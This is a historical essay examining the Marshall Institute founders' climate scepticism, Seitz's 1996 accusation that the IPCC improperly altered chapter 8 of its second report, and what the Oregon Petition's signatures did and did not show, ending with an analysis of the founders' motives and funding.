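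By 1991 the founders had largely stopped relying on the sun. The abstract of their journal article *Global warming* (Jastrow, Nierenberg and Seitz, 1991) does not mention it. They argued instead that climate models had failed because the models predicted more warming in the Northern Hemisphere, at high latitudes and in the United States than anyone had observed.

By 1992 Nierenberg still advised waiting, but he expected much less warming than his committee had in *Changing Climate*. In 1983 the committee thought doubled carbon dioxide would probably bring 1.5 to 3 °C of warming. In 1992, according to Oreskes and Conway, he insisted on at most 1 °C by the end of the twenty-first century, which he got by extending the past trend in a straight line. This ignored how the oceans delay warming, which Charney's group had described in 1979.

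Satellites have now measured the sun's brightness through four complete cycles of about eleven years. It still rises and falls by about 0.1 per cent, with no upward trend. The sun became quieter, as the founders had suggested it might, and the cycle that peaked in 2014 was the weakest for about a century, but the Earth kept warming. The decade from 2015 to 2024 was about three-quarters of a degree warmer than the 1980s, so the temperature has already passed Jastrow's half-degree, long before carbon dioxide could double from its 1992 level.

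The world has warmed by roughly 0.2 °C per decade since 1990. The IPCC's first forecast of 0.3 °C was too high, but the institute's 0.06 °C was much further off. In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC estimated that the sun's forcing since 1750 was close to zero and almost certainly smaller than a tenth of a watt per square metre, compared with about 2.7 watts from human activity. A brighter sun would also have warmed the whole atmosphere, but the stratosphere has cooled, as expected from greenhouse gases, which warm only the lower atmosphere.

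This evidence rules out the sun as the main cause of the warming after 1940, but the sun could have contributed to the warming before then, the part of the record that first interested Jastrow.

### Inside the Bush White House

President George H. W. Bush had promised in his 1988 campaign to meet the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". His Secretary of State, James Baker, said in January 1989 that the world could not wait for scientists to resolve every uncertainty. The main sceptic was Bush's chief of staff, John Sununu, who had a doctorate in mechanical engineering. He often disagreed with the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, according to DeSmog's *John H. Sununu*.

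Nierenberg presented the institute's findings to White House staff in person. Oreskes and Conway write that his audience came from the budget office, the Council of Economic Advisers and the offices for cabinet affairs and policy development, and that the briefing stopped the momentum towards action. Jastrow made a similar claim in February 1991, when he wrote to an official of the American Petroleum Institute that scientists generally held the report responsible for the administration's opposition to carbon taxes. But the oil industry group had good reason to welcome such influence, and Jastrow's critics also had reason to make the report look powerful.

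Evidence suggests that the White House was already moving this way. In May 1989, months before the report came out, the budget office tried to change Hansen's upcoming testimony to Congress. Sununu also followed climate research. In November he mentioned in Newsweek a new model by Warren Washington and Gerald Meehl, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, and the Wall Street Journal claimed that the two had halved their estimate of warming. Washington sent a telegram to Sununu, who spoke to him by phone and referred him to D. Allan Bromley, the president's science adviser.

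Washington (1989), in *Correspondence Warren Washington to D Allan Bromley*, explained the mistake. His new model included a moving ocean and took too much computing to run until the temperature settled. The figure in Newsweek therefore described a warming that was still under way, and the final value "certainly would be larger". He advised Bromley to wait for the IPCC's report, due in 1990. So Sununu could find grounds for doubt without the institute, though it gave him three eminent scientists who shared his conclusion. Hengeveld reports that some people blamed the institute for American reluctance to accept emission goals at a ministerial conference in Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, that November.

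Sununu left the White House in 1991, and in June 1992 Bush signed the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change. Bromley's appointment, which some accounts credit with making this possible, cannot by itself explain the decision, because he was already in his post when Washington wrote to him in 1989, two and a half years earlier. The convention set no binding limits on emissions, so Bush could sign it and still refuse the carbon taxes and fuel restrictions that Jastrow said the following month the evidence did not justify.

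## Was the UN climate panel's second report altered improperly, as Seitz charged?

The Marshall Institute's first climate reports had offered its own estimates of how much the Earth would warm. In June 1996 the institute's chairman, Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, instead attacked how the IPCC had reached its conclusions. In a Wall Street Journal article, *A Major Deception on Global Warming*, Seitz (1996) accused the panel of changing a key chapter of its second report after scientists and governments had accepted it. He wrote that in more than sixty years as a scientist he had "never witnessed a more disturbing corruption of the peer-review process".

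The IPCC agreed that the chapter had changed. It denied that it had broken its rules or hidden any doubts.

### How the panel wrote the report

Scientists from many countries volunteer to write the IPCC's assessments, and outside experts and governments review their drafts. The Second Assessment Report had three parts, and the one on physical science had eleven chapters. According to the National Center for Science Education, 400 scientists drafted the reports and 500 more reviewed them.

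Governments "approve" the short Summary for Policymakers line by line, but they only "accept" the chapters, which means they trust the authors to have dealt properly with the reviewers' comments.

Chapter 8 covered "detection", showing that the climate has changed more than it would naturally, and "attribution", showing why. Its lead author was Benjamin Santer, a climate scientist at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. In *Close Encounters of the Absurd Kind*, Santer (2010) recalls that at least two other people had turned the job down. His team was not complete until April 1994, months after work on the other chapters had started, and the chapter's draft was less polished than the others when governments discussed it.

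### How a fingerprint study works

More sunlight, more greenhouse gas or chance could each raise the Earth's average temperature by half a degree, so the average reveals little about the cause. A *fingerprint study* looks at where the warming occurs. Cooling of the stratosphere, for example, points to greenhouse gases rather than the sun. Edwards and Schneider (1997) describe another clue in *The 1995 IPCC Report*: sulphate particles from burning coal and oil cool mainly the Northern Hemisphere, by day and especially in summer.

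Researchers run a climate model with one cause, or a combination, and map the changes it predicts. They then compare this map with the observed changes, often by calculating a correlation:

r = Σ(Oₓ − Ō)(Mₓ − M̄) / √[Σ(Oₓ − Ō)² × Σ(Mₓ − M̄)²]

Oₓ is the observed temperature change at place x, Mₓ is the change in the model, and Ō and M̄ are their averages over all places. If the two maps have exactly the same shape, r is 1, and if they are unrelated, it is about 0. When the human influence is growing, r should rise over the years. To see whether chance could explain the rise, researchers check how often a rise as large appears in a long model run with no outside influences. This test is reliable only if the model's natural ups and downs are realistic, which was hard to check in 1995 because the thermometer record was short.

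Early models included only carbon dioxide and fitted the observations badly. They implied that the world should already have warmed by about 1 °C, twice the observed amount, and that the north should have warmed more than the south. Patrick Michaels, a climatologist at the University of Virginia and a prominent critic of the IPCC, had correctly pointed this out. When modellers added sulphates, the fit improved, and the correlation with observations grew over time. Edwards and Schneider still estimated a roughly 10 per cent chance that the pattern was a fluke. The case for a human influence therefore also relied on basic physics and evidence about past climates.

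### From Madrid to the Wall Street Journal

The IPCC sent governments and lobby groups a draft of chapter 8 dated 9 October 1995. When Santer arrived in Madrid on 26 November, the day before delegates from 96 countries were due to discuss the draft, he received a stack of comments he had never seen.

Saudi Arabia and Kuwait wanted a very weak statement about human influence, or none. A smaller group met to work through the evidence with the authors, but neither country took part. The delegate from Kenya, who had proposed dropping the chapter, did attend. Stephen Schneider, who sat next to him, recalls that after several hours the delegate told the full meeting he was convinced. On the last evening the delegates argued about whether to call the human influence "measurable", "appreciable", "detectable" or "substantial". Bert Bolin, the IPCC's chairman, suggested "discernible", and the summary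 concluded that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate".

Kevin Trenberth, the lead author of another chapter, writes in *Some impressions of the IPCC Working Group I 1995 Final (Fifth) Plenary* that the interpreters left at about eight o'clock and that only some 30 per cent of the nations were still there when the Madrid meeting closed after midnight. He complained that in the final hours all the wording was Saudi Arabia's, although most delegates preferred alternatives. He was angry and may have exaggerated, but his note suggests that political pressure in Madrid mostly weakened the summary, which is the opposite of what Seitz implied.

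Santer revised the chapter in early December, and the report came out in the spring of 1996. The Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that opposed early limits on emissions, compared the draft with the published text and sent journalists a nine-page memo alleging "scientific cleansing". The newsletter Energy Daily reported the charge on 22 May. Seitz's article followed on 12 June, a few weeks before governments were to meet in Geneva to discuss limits on emissions.

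### What came out and what went in

Seitz counted more than fifteen changed or deleted sections. The biggest deletion was a "Concluding Summary" at the end of the chapter. The table compares some disputed passages, drawing on the Global Climate Coalition's memo, *The IPCC* (1996), and Santer's email to the report's authors, *Revisions to Chapter 8* (1996).

| October 1995 draft | Published chapter |
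|---|---|
| On when scientists will be able to detect human-induced change and attribute it unambiguously: "the best answer to this question is, 'We do not know'" | "The answer to this question must be subjective"; some scientists think no answer is possible yet, others that they have already detected a human effect |
| Few "if any" would argue that "unambiguous" attribution has happened or is likely in the next "several years" | "Few" would argue that "completely unambiguous" attribution has happened or is likely in the next "few years" |
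| No study has "positively attributed all or part of that change" to people or measured the size of their effect | Pattern studies have not measured the size of the effect, but it may be "non-negligible" |
| Scientists "have been unable" to reconstruct a satisfactory picture of the past 1,000 years of climate | "Initial attempts are now being made" |
| None of a group of studies shows "clear evidence" that greenhouse gases caused the observed changes | Deleted; the coalition lists no replacement |

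Seitz quoted the last of these sentences as if it covered all the research in the chapter. According to the coalition's own memo, it referred to pattern studies that considered carbon dioxide without sulphates. These were the older studies, whose poor fit was already well known.

### Did the text change after governments had accepted it?

The chapter did change after governments accepted it, but the IPCC's officers said that the governments had accepted it on condition that its authors revise it. Bolin and the two chairmen of the science group, John Houghton and Luiz Gylvan Meira Filho, wrote to the Journal that Seitz had mistaken the October draft for the final version. They quoted comments that the United States government had sent before the Madrid meeting, asking the IPCC to make sure that authors would "modify their text in an appropriate manner following discussion in Madrid". This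 is good evidence, because an outside party wrote it before there was any controversy.

The coalition conceded that Houghton might have told delegates the authors would bring the chapters into line with the summary. It objected that he spoke after midnight, when most delegates had left and the building was about to close. Trenberth's note supports this account of the time. But an announcement to the remaining delegates is hard to reconcile with the memo's claim that someone had "secretly" rewritten the chapter.

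The full IPCC accepted the whole report in Rome in mid-December, but accounts conflict about which version it accepted. Seitz and the coalition wrote that it was the old text, while Edwards and Schneider write that it was the new one. Santer had finished his changes by then, but the delegates may not have read them.

In *Peer Review*, Paul Edwards (2022) goes too far in calling the charges "demonstrably untrue" on the grounds that the governments had made the changes by consensus. The governments had agreed on the summary's wording, but Santer wrote the chapter's final text, and according to an earlier account by Edwards and Schneider, nobody reviewed it again.

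### Did the rules allow it?

The coalition said that nothing in the IPCC's rules allowed anyone to change a chapter after its acceptance. Santer and forty colleagues said that the rules required the changes, because authors have to respond to comments. Edwards and Schneider read the rules and found that both sides had overstated their case. Authors did have to respond to comments, but no rule specified when a chapter became final, and the rules "neither allow nor prohibit" changes after acceptance.

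Schneider was not neutral, since he had helped defend the chapter in Madrid and signed Santer's letter. But this finding undercut the letter's claim, and he and Edwards admitted that Seitz's reading was "not completely implausible".

The governments' silence is stronger evidence that Santer did what they expected. According to the IPCC's officers in *Reply to the Seitz, Singer, and Elsaesser letters* (1996), none of the 96 countries challenged the changes or the procedure. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait had fought the finding for three days and had good reason to complain if they thought Santer had cheated.

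Fred Singer, a physicist and frequent ally of Seitz on climate, raised a better objection in a letter to the Journal. Nature had reported that IPCC officials wanted the chapter to match the summary, and Singer pointed out that a summary ought to follow the chapter. It would be a serious fault if Santer had written into the chapter a conclusion that the delegates had invented. But the October draft already concluded, "Taken together, these results point towards a human influence on climate", and the sentence from Madrid is not clearly stronger.

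### Did the changes hide uncertainty?

Santer replied that about a fifth of the published chapter dealt with uncertainties. He had cut the concluding summary because no other chapter had two summaries, and had moved about half of its content into another section. At three drafting meetings he had fought to keep the pages on uncertainty when colleagues wanted to cut them as repetitive. The chapter still warned, in a passage collected in *IPCC 1995 Scientific Assessment Highlights* (1997), that statements about human influence are "inherently probabilistic". Energy Daily had made the cuts look worse by ending its quotation just before the published chapter's statement that some scientists thought no answer was possible yet.

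The critics still had a point about emphasis. Many readers of a long technical chapter read only its summary, where they would no longer find the blunt statement that no study had positively attributed the warming to people. Nature's editors thought the coalition's attack was politically motivated and mostly false, but they also saw "a subtle shift" towards the report's conclusions. That seems a fair description of the changes in the table. The shift does not amount to Seitz's charge of deceiving policymakers, because caveats made up three-quarters of the key paragraph in the summary written for them.

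The coalition also objected to the new claim that the human effect might be "non-negligible", and asked why nobody could measure it if that was true. A correlation study can find the human pattern without measuring its strength, because doubling every number on the model's map leaves the correlation, r, unchanged. However, the coalition was right that policymakers needed to know the strength.

Other critics turned to Santer's own research. Singer said the conclusion rested on two of Santer's papers, although the chapter cited more than 130. However, some of the new evidence Santer had presented to the other authors in July 1995 did not appear in Nature until a year later. Michaels argued that this result would disappear over a longer period. Santer's group tested a longer record and reported in Nature in December 1996 that the result became stronger.

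### What the Journal printed

The Journal published Santer's reply on 25 June with small changes, but left out the names of the forty scientists who had signed it with him. It also cut more than half of the letter from the IPCC's officers, including their explanation of the review process. The American Meteorological Society and UCAR then released both letters in full in *An open letter to Ben Santer* (1996), which complained that one opinion piece in a newspaper can count for as much as a letter from forty specialists.

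Newspapers often drop long lists of signatures, but these names would have helped readers who could not judge the science. Seitz had mentioned in his article that he had led the National Academy of Sciences and the American Physical Society. The Journal's readers saw this famous physicist answered by one scientist most of them had never heard of, although forty others had signed the reply.

On 11 July the Journal printed further letters from Seitz, Singer and another critic, Hugh Ellsaesser, and on 23 July it printed replies from Santer and the IPCC's officers. Santer wrote that the Journal had received many letters supporting him but had published only two.

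Seitz had not attended the Madrid meeting and did not contact Santer or the IPCC before publishing. He admitted that he was "in no position to know" who had made the main changes, but he named Santer as presumably responsible. Santer spent most of that summer answering the charges and gave dozens of interviews, which kept him from his research. He wrote that the attacks had also harmed his family's well-being.

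### New rules

After Madrid, Trenberth warned that the IPCC could not continue without substantial changes to its procedures. In 1999 it revised its rules and assigned review editors to each chapter, experienced scientists who oversee how the authors respond to comments. *IPCC Review Editors Comments Online*, on a critic's blog, quotes their duties, which include making sure that the text reflects "genuine controversies". The current rules also settle the question that Seitz raised, by openly permitting the kind of revision that Singer objected to. Apart from minor editing, authors may change an accepted chapter only to make it consistent with the approved summary, and they must list the changes in writing.

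Since its 2007 report, the IPCC has also published its drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' answers. In 2010 an independent panel of scientists found the review process essentially sound but worried that authors under time pressure might neglect some comments. The science volume of the 2021 report alone drew about 78,000 comments. Edwards, who helped to write that volume, recalls that one of his chapter's three review editors was exceptionally diligent and the other two less so.

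### The finding since 1996

The IPCC's next report, in 2001, concluded that greenhouse gases had likely caused most of the warming of the previous fifty years, as CLIVAR's *International Detection & Attribution Group* recounts. By 2021 the IPCC called it "unequivocal" that people had warmed the atmosphere, oceans and land. It also estimated, as it could not in 1995, that people had warmed the Earth's surface by about 1.1 °C since the late nineteenth century, which is essentially all the warming observed. The 1995 report's word "discernible" proved cautious, but Seitz did not come to accept it, and in 1998 he endorsed a petition that denied there was convincing evidence of dangerous warming.

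## What did the Oregon Petition's signatures prove?

In early 1998 thousands of Americans with scientific training received a packet with a letter from Frederick Seitz, an eight-page article about carbon dioxide and a petition card. The petition asked the United States government to reject the Kyoto Protocol, a December 1997 treaty that would make industrial countries limit their greenhouse gas emissions. Arthur Robinson, a chemist, organised the mailing from the Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, a small private organisation he directed. According to EBSCO's *Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine (OISM)*, the institute had six faculty members in 2024 and worked mainly on medicine, teaching materials and civil emergencies.

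About 17,000 people had signed by May 1998, and after a second round of mailings the list reached 31,487. Robinson said the signatures disproved the claim that scientists agreed about global warming.

### What people signed

In *Global Warming Petition Project*, Jagt (1998) posted the packet's full text to an internet newsgroup that April. The petition said there was no convincing evidence that greenhouse gases were causing, or would cause in the foreseeable future, "catastrophic heating of the Earth's atmosphere and disruption of the Earth's climate". It added that limits on these gases would harm the environment, science and human health, and that more carbon dioxide would benefit plants and animals.

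In *Misleading by Petition*, an article for Skeptic magazine, Whittenberger counted about twenty claims in the petition's four sentences. Some had better support than others. Extra carbon dioxide helps many plants grow, and the article enclosed with the petition cited field experiments in which it raised wheat yields by 10 per cent with plenty of water and by 23 per cent in dry conditions. A botanist might have signed because of that claim while doubting the others.

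The word "catastrophic" also made the climate claim narrower than it looked. A scientist could accept the IPCC's 1995 finding of a "discernible human influence" and still sign. Seitz went further than the petition in his covering letter. He wrote that research did not show that using fossil fuels was harmful at all, and signed as a past president of the National Academy of Sciences.

Robinson, Sallie Baliunas (the astronomer who had worked with Jastrow on the sun), Willie Soon and Zachary Robinson wrote the article. It gave the Marshall Institute's address in Washington below that of the Oregon institute. Its main evidence was the satellite record, which showed the lower atmosphere cooling by about 0.05 °C per decade since 1979. In May 1998 the Global Climate Coalition's *Climate Watch Brief* (1998), an industry newsletter that supported the petition, reported that two researchers had found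 an error in the satellite readings. Correcting it would turn the cooling into a slight warming. The scientists who kept the record accepted the error but said the overall trend was still downward. Their record now shows warming of roughly 0.15 °C per decade.

The article also said that nobody had determined for certain where the extra carbon dioxide came from, and that warming oceans could have released it. The authors' own figures rule this out. People were emitting 5.5 billion tonnes of carbon a year, while the amount in the air was rising by only 3 billion. The oceans, plants and soils must therefore have been absorbing 2.5 billion tonnes a year more than they gave off. Robinson was still making the argument at a press briefing ten years later, where he compared the oceans to a fizzy drink that loses its bubbles as it warms, according to Science News' *When Is a Consensus on Climate Not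 a Consensus?*

### The academy and its former president

The article closely resembled a paper from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Steven Dutch, a science professor who received the packet, recalled that the article had the typefaces and paper of a journal reprint, and that he became suspicious only when he looked for a citation and found none. His account appears in the source notes to David Lipsky's *The Parrot and the Igloo*, a book hostile to the petition.

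The academy's governing council responded on 20 April with its *Statement of the Council of the NAS Regarding Global Change Petition* (1998). The council said that the petition had nothing to do with the academy and that neither the *Proceedings* nor any other peer-reviewed journal had published the article. It mentioned Seitz only as "a former president of this Academy". Of the council's seventeen members, one abstained and another could not take part.

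The council said less about climate science. It wrote that the petition did not reflect the conclusions of the academy's expert reports, and quoted a 1991–92 study that had found the threat of warming "sufficient to merit prompt responses" despite considerable uncertainties. It did not discuss the satellites, the sun or any other argument in the article. Most council members were chemists, biologists or mathematicians with no more claim to expertise on climate than many of the signers, so the statement's authority on climate depended on the study it quoted. That study was about six years old and was a panel's assessment rather than a poll of the academy's members.

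Robinson told *Science*, as quoted in Lipsky's notes, that he had used the *Proceedings* as a model "only to put the information in a format that scientists like to read". The organisers said they had given the project its own name and postal address to get each scientist's independent opinion, "without any implied endorsements of individuals, groups, or institutions". That is hard to reconcile with a covering letter from a man who gave his former post at the academy under his name. Supporters saw the value of the title. In early April the Global Climate Coalition had announced that the signers included "at least one former president of the National Academy of Sciences".

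Seitz used his reputation to lend the petition credibility, which he was entitled to do. The article's design was a more serious matter because it could lead readers to think that the academy's journal had reviewed the work.

### Thirty-one thousand out of how many?

A news release in Capitalism Magazine's *More Than 15,000 Scientists Protest Kyoto Accord* (1998) called the petition a "freely expressed vote" and contrasted it with the claimed consensus of 2,500 climate scientists. But a vote has a list of eligible voters and a way to vote no, whereas the petition card had space only for a signature, and the organisers did not report how many cards they had sent out.

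Without that number, nobody can work out how much support the petition had. Suppose N people receive a card, S of them sign and R reply that they disagree. If everyone who replies is sincere, the share who agree, p, must lie between two limits:

S/N ≤ p ≤ 1 − R/N

If Robinson had sent 100,000 cards, 31,487 signatures would mean at least 31 per cent of the recipients agreed. With a million cards, the minimum would be 3 per cent. The upper limit depends on R, which the organisers did not report either.

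The second round was no easier to interpret. According to Whittenberger, Robinson mailed packets to people listed in *American Men and Women of Science*, a biographical directory, and arranged for them to pass more packets to colleagues. Others could request a packet through the project's website, and these requests produced about 5 per cent of the signed cards. In *scientists deny man-made global warming*, a supporter's account, Avery (2008) adds that Robinson sent new copies to the original signers and asked them to recruit others. Most people now on the list signed or re-signed after October 2007, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, so the totals from the two rounds overlap.

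Signers needed a bachelor's degree or higher in a suitable scientific field. Snopes gives the project's breakdown: 9,029 people with doctorates, 7,157 with master's degrees, 2,586 doctors and vets, and 12,715 with bachelor's degrees. Skeptical Science's *The tricks employed by the flawed OISM Petition Project to cast doubt* puts the total at about 0.3 per cent of the 10.6 million Americans who had earned science degrees since 1970–71.

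Critics often quote this percentage, but it does not show that the other 99.7 per cent disagreed, since most of them probably never saw a card. Because more than ten million people were eligible, an organiser who posted enough cards could collect 30,000 signatures for a view that only a small minority held, so the total is weak evidence of what most eligible people thought. Yet Whittenberger quotes Robinson as saying that if American scientists had a consensus, the number of signers showed that it was against the idea of human-caused warming. The signatures did show that scientists were not unanimous, but the IPCC had never claimed that they were.

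Few of the signers had studied the climate. At the 2008 briefing, Robinson said they included 40 climatologists, 341 meteorologists and 114 atmospheric scientists, together about 1.6 per cent of the total. These figures describe the signers' training, not their jobs. In an email that Whittenberger quotes, Robinson defended the broad eligibility rule by calling climate science "a very simple discipline" with limited data that are easy to understand. The error about the oceans in his own article suggests that the discipline is harder than he claimed.

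There is no good count of how many signers publish climate research. Gigafact's *Do the 31,000 signatures of the OISM Petition Project invalidate the scientific* (2025) cites a 2021 review of 88,125 climate papers, more than 99 per cent of which agreed that people are changing the climate. The review counted papers, so scientists with many papers carry more weight. It also tested a different claim from the petition's, since a paper can attribute warming to people without calling it catastrophic. Still, it is much better evidence than the petition of what specialists have concluded from their research.

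### Asking the signers again

In 2001 Scientific American's *Climate of Uncertainty* reported a check of the first list. The magazine randomly sampled 30 of the 1,400 signers who claimed a doctorate in a climate-related science, and identified 26 of the 30.

| Result | People |
|---|---|
| Still agreed with the petition | 11 |
| Would not sign it now | 6 |
| Did not remember it | 3 |
| Did not answer repeated messages | 5 |
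| Had died | 1 |

Of the eleven who still agreed, one was an active climate researcher and two others had relevant expertise. The other eight had signed after an informal look at the evidence. The magazine estimated that the petition had a core of about 200 climate researchers, "a respectable number" but a small part of the field. It seems to have based this on the three people with relevant expertise among the twenty who gave an answer, which is 15 per cent, or 210 out of 1,400. With such a small sample, the true figure could be from about 45 to 530. If only the active researcher counts, the estimate falls to 70.

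The six who would no longer sign may have changed their minds because the IPCC had since published a stronger report, so their answers don't prove that the packet misled them. The check does support one of Robinson's more modest aims. In his February 1998 newsletter, quoted in Lipsky's notes, he wrote that a long list of names would make it harder to dismiss opponents as "crackpots or industrial shills". Some qualified people did agree with him, and there is no sign that industry had paid them to.

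The fake names attracted more attention than they deserved, since a few of them do not invalidate thousands of real signatures. Pranksters got the pop singer Geri Halliwell onto the list twice, and Robinson said that with thousands of signatures arriving there was "no way of filtering out a fake", according to DeSmog's *Oregon Petition*. The Global Climate Coalition blamed activists and computer hackers. The organisers later said they had checked signers' identities and degrees but did not explain how, while Science News reported that nobody had vetted the signers. Other petitions have had the same problem. The Washington Times (2019) found Mickey Mouse and the headmaster of Hogwarts among the 11,258 "world scientists" who had declared a climate emergency.

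### Petitions from concerned scientists

In the 1980s, Seitz had been on the side that a petition drive opposed. Signers of the pledge against SDI, which began at Cornell and the University of Illinois, called the programme "ill conceived and dangerous" and promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", as quoted by the APS. The pledge's organisers, unlike Robinson, could often say what share of a group had signed. At Illinois, 53 of 73 physics faculty members had signed by the end of September 1985, according to AIP's magazine. The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985) reported that majorities of the physics faculty had signed at twelve universities, but only a third at Harvard. A year later, a newspaper report quoted on the UC Berkeley CS Division's web page *Statement on Star Wars* (1985) put the share at nearly 60 per cent of the combined faculties of twenty leading departments.

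Signing the pledge was also a bigger commitment, since it meant turning down research money, although this was no sacrifice for people who would never have applied. But colleagues could see who had refused to sign, and The Scientist's *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* objected that this put improper pressure on researchers. Like the Oregon Petition, the pledge mixed science with policy, so someone who thought a missile shield was feasible but dangerous could have signed.

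In 1986 Seitz became acting chairman of a rival group, the Science and Engineering Committee for a Secure World. About 90 scientists joined, half of them physicists, and its spokesman told a Senate subcommittee that thousands more agreed.

The UCS's *World Scientists' Warning to Humanity* of November 1992 is closer to the Oregon Petition. About 1,700 scientists signed it, including a majority of the living Nobel laureates in the sciences. It covered the ozone layer, water, oceans, soil, forests, extinctions and population growth as well as the climate, and said that only one or a few decades remained in which to act. No signer could have been an expert on all of this, and readers can't tell from the total how many scientists had declined to sign. The Nobel prizes served the same purpose as Seitz's title. Published climate research supported the warning far better than it supported Robinson's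 article, but readers could learn that only from the research, not from the number of signatures.

A large number of signatures may reflect only how hard the organisers worked and how many people they reached. In *Now That's A Petition*, Zimmer (2005) describes how the Discovery Institute, which opposes the theory of evolution, collected 400 scientists' signatures in four years. An archaeologist who supported the theory then gathered 7,733 in four days through his website.

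To measure what share of experts hold a view, a pollster must choose a known group with relevant knowledge, put a precise question to a random sample of its members, and report how many did not reply. Two polls on SDI in the spring of 1986 show why this matters. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reports that William Shurcliff, a retired Harvard physicist, wrote to all 1,505 members of the National Academy of Sciences living in the United States. He told them in his first sentence that SDI was "doomed to failure", much as Robinson later enclosed only his own side's article. Of the 530 who replied, 461 opposed SDI and 20 supported it. Because almost two-thirds did not answer, the share of all members who opposed it could have been anywhere from 31 to 99 per cent.

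The UCS paid for the other poll, but a professional firm carried it out, interviewing 549 physicists chosen at random from the APS's membership list. They called SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54 per cent to 29, with a sampling error of about four points. This majority was clear but far smaller than Shurcliff's 23 to 1 among academy members, who come from every science and might have differed from physicists anyway. The firm also asked separately about opinions that the pledge had combined. Two-thirds of the physicists thought it improbable that SDI could protect the whole population, but more expected than doubted that a defence could protect missile silos, which was close to what Jastrow had argued. Seventy-seven per cent supported basic research on missile defence, for which thousands of their colleagues had pledged to refuse money.

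## Why did these physicists take the side they took?

Seitz, Jastrow and Nierenberg said they opposed early action on global warming because the evidence was too weak to justify it. Others have pointed to their politics, their profession or their funding. More than one of these explanations can be true, and some fit the institute's later years better than its early ones.

### From communism to regulation

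In *Merchants of Doubt*, Oreskes and Conway argue that the founders were fierce anti-communists who came to see government regulation as a step towards socialism. If burning fuel harms people who had no part in buying or selling it, its price is too low and governments have a reason to intervene. Oreskes and Conway think the founders could not accept this conclusion, so they disputed the science behind it.

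*Roundtable Review of Merchants of Doubt* (Hamblin, Weart and colleagues, 2011) contains comments on the book by four historians and a reply from Oreskes and Conway. One historian, Ronald Doel, had described the founders as libertarians. Oreskes and Conway preferred "market fundamentalists", a term they took from the financier George Soros. They pointed out that Jastrow had built up a NASA institute and that Nierenberg had sought hundreds of millions of federal dollars for Scripps, so neither man wanted a minimal state.

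A dislike of regulation would explain why the same few people turned up in so many disputes. The book's evidence convinced Spencer Weart, another of the four, that Nierenberg had helped to change the summary of a 1983 report on acid rain after the Reagan administration asked for less urgent warnings. Weart added that the change made little difference, because the press saw that the panel wanted immediate action.

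Weart called the book "a prosecutor's case, and a convincing one". Neil Maher agreed that the founders had deliberately spread doubt, but he was less sure of the motive ("Maybe, but maybe not") because Oreskes and Conway left most of that argument to a final chapter with too little evidence. Doel warned against simple labels and gave the example of Laurence Kulp, a geochemist who played down acid rain in the 1980s. The book mentions that colleagues called him a "theochemist" because of his religious views. According to Doel, graduate students had coined the nickname some thirty years earlier, and Kulp had since become an advocate of evolution and drifted away from fundamentalism.

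The dates also do not quite fit the book's account. Oreskes and Conway write that when the Cold War ended, the founders looked for a new threat and "found it in environmentalism". But the institute published its first climate report in late 1989, two years before the Soviet Union dissolved, and its authors already knew the subject. Nierenberg had helped to write the Jason report on carbon dioxide in 1979, and Jastrow had set James Hansen to work on the greenhouse effect. The founders could still have disliked regulation all along, but their interest in climate did not depend on the end of the Cold War.

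### Physicists who had lost their place

In the abstract of *Experiences of modernity in the greenhouse*, the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen suggests that the founders joined the opposition to environmentalism to defend their view of science and "of themselves as a physicist elite". Physicists had gained great influence in Washington by building the atomic bomb. From the 1960s they had to share that influence with other scientists, including ecologists and climate modellers, and with a public that had become more suspicious of technology.

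Lahsen drew on ten years of research and more than a hundred interviews with scientists and people who knew American climate politics. The blog post *On Why They Deny* (2008) quotes her conclusion that the three men faced challenges to "the privilege to which they had grown accustomed". She also found that few new scientists had joined the firmest sceptics since the late 1980s, as one would expect if their views came from the experience of one generation. Sallie Baliunas and Willie Soon, who worked with the institute and were far younger than its founders, are exceptions.

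Lahsen later looked beyond the three founders to less vocal sympathisers at mainstream research institutions. In *Anatomy of Dissent* (Lahsen 2010), the summary of a conference talk, she traced their doubts partly to their training and to the branch of their discipline they worked in. Her 2013 article of the same name stressed some groups' bad experiences with environmentalism and the rise of climate modelling. If these quieter sceptics, who were not public advocates for anyone, reached similar views, then a scientist did not need a sponsor to doubt the models.

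However, many physicists of the same standing took the other side. Hans Bethe was older than Seitz, owed much of his prestige to the bomb and opposed SDI. Henry Kendall led the UCS when it published its 1992 warning about the environment. Loss of status cannot explain why Seitz and Bethe disagreed, since both belonged to the elite that was losing it.

Politics better explains their choice of side. Weart traces the split among American physicists to the early 1950s, when they argued over whether to build the hydrogen bomb and whether Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos laboratory, was a security risk. They divided again over nuclear test fallout, missile defence and the Vietnam War, which split even the Jason panel. Weart thinks the campaign against nuclear power, which many scientists considered entirely wrong-headed, probably turned the founders against anything that resembled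 environmentalism. So the founders had chosen a side long before they discussed the climate. Lahsen's account better explains why three physicists felt able to overrule climate specialists and publish a report without peer review.

### Who paid the institute

In the 1980s the institute relied on conservative foundations, including Sarah Scaife and John M. Olin, and said it took no money from corporations. By the late 1990s it had changed that policy. ExxonMobil gave it $715,000 between 1998 and 2008, then stopped funding it and several similar groups.

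The first climate report therefore came out about nine years before the first of these grants. Oreskes and Conway themselves stress that the earliest coordinated corporate campaign against carbon limits they could find began in 1989, six years after *Changing Climate*, which they regard as Nierenberg's first attempt to play down the problem. Others dispute that reading of the report, but the dates are clear. Jastrow was writing to the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's lobby group, by 1991, but his letter was about the report's influence and is not evidence of a payment. Unless earlier gifts come to light, oil money did not cause the institute's turn to climate.

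The grants were also fairly small, averaging $65,000 a year, or about 6 per cent of the $1.09 million the institute spent in the year to October 2015. That percentage is only a rough guide, because the institute's budget varied and it had other corporate donors. The foundations probably mattered more. They could choose to support people who already opposed regulation, so they had no need to tell Jastrow what to think about the sun.

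Money can affect a debate without changing any scientist's mind. Suppose a hundred scientists have honest doubts about a climate model, and a donor pays for an office, a newsletter and press seminars for the five who also oppose carbon taxes. The public will hear mostly those five scientists' doubts, even though none of the five has lied or taken a bribe. Lahsen (2005), in *Technocracy, Democracy, and U.S. Climate Politics*, concluded that political interests had started an important part of the media campaigns about climate since the early 1990s. This is compatible with her view that the founders had their own reasons for taking part.

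### The 1998 plan and a director who left
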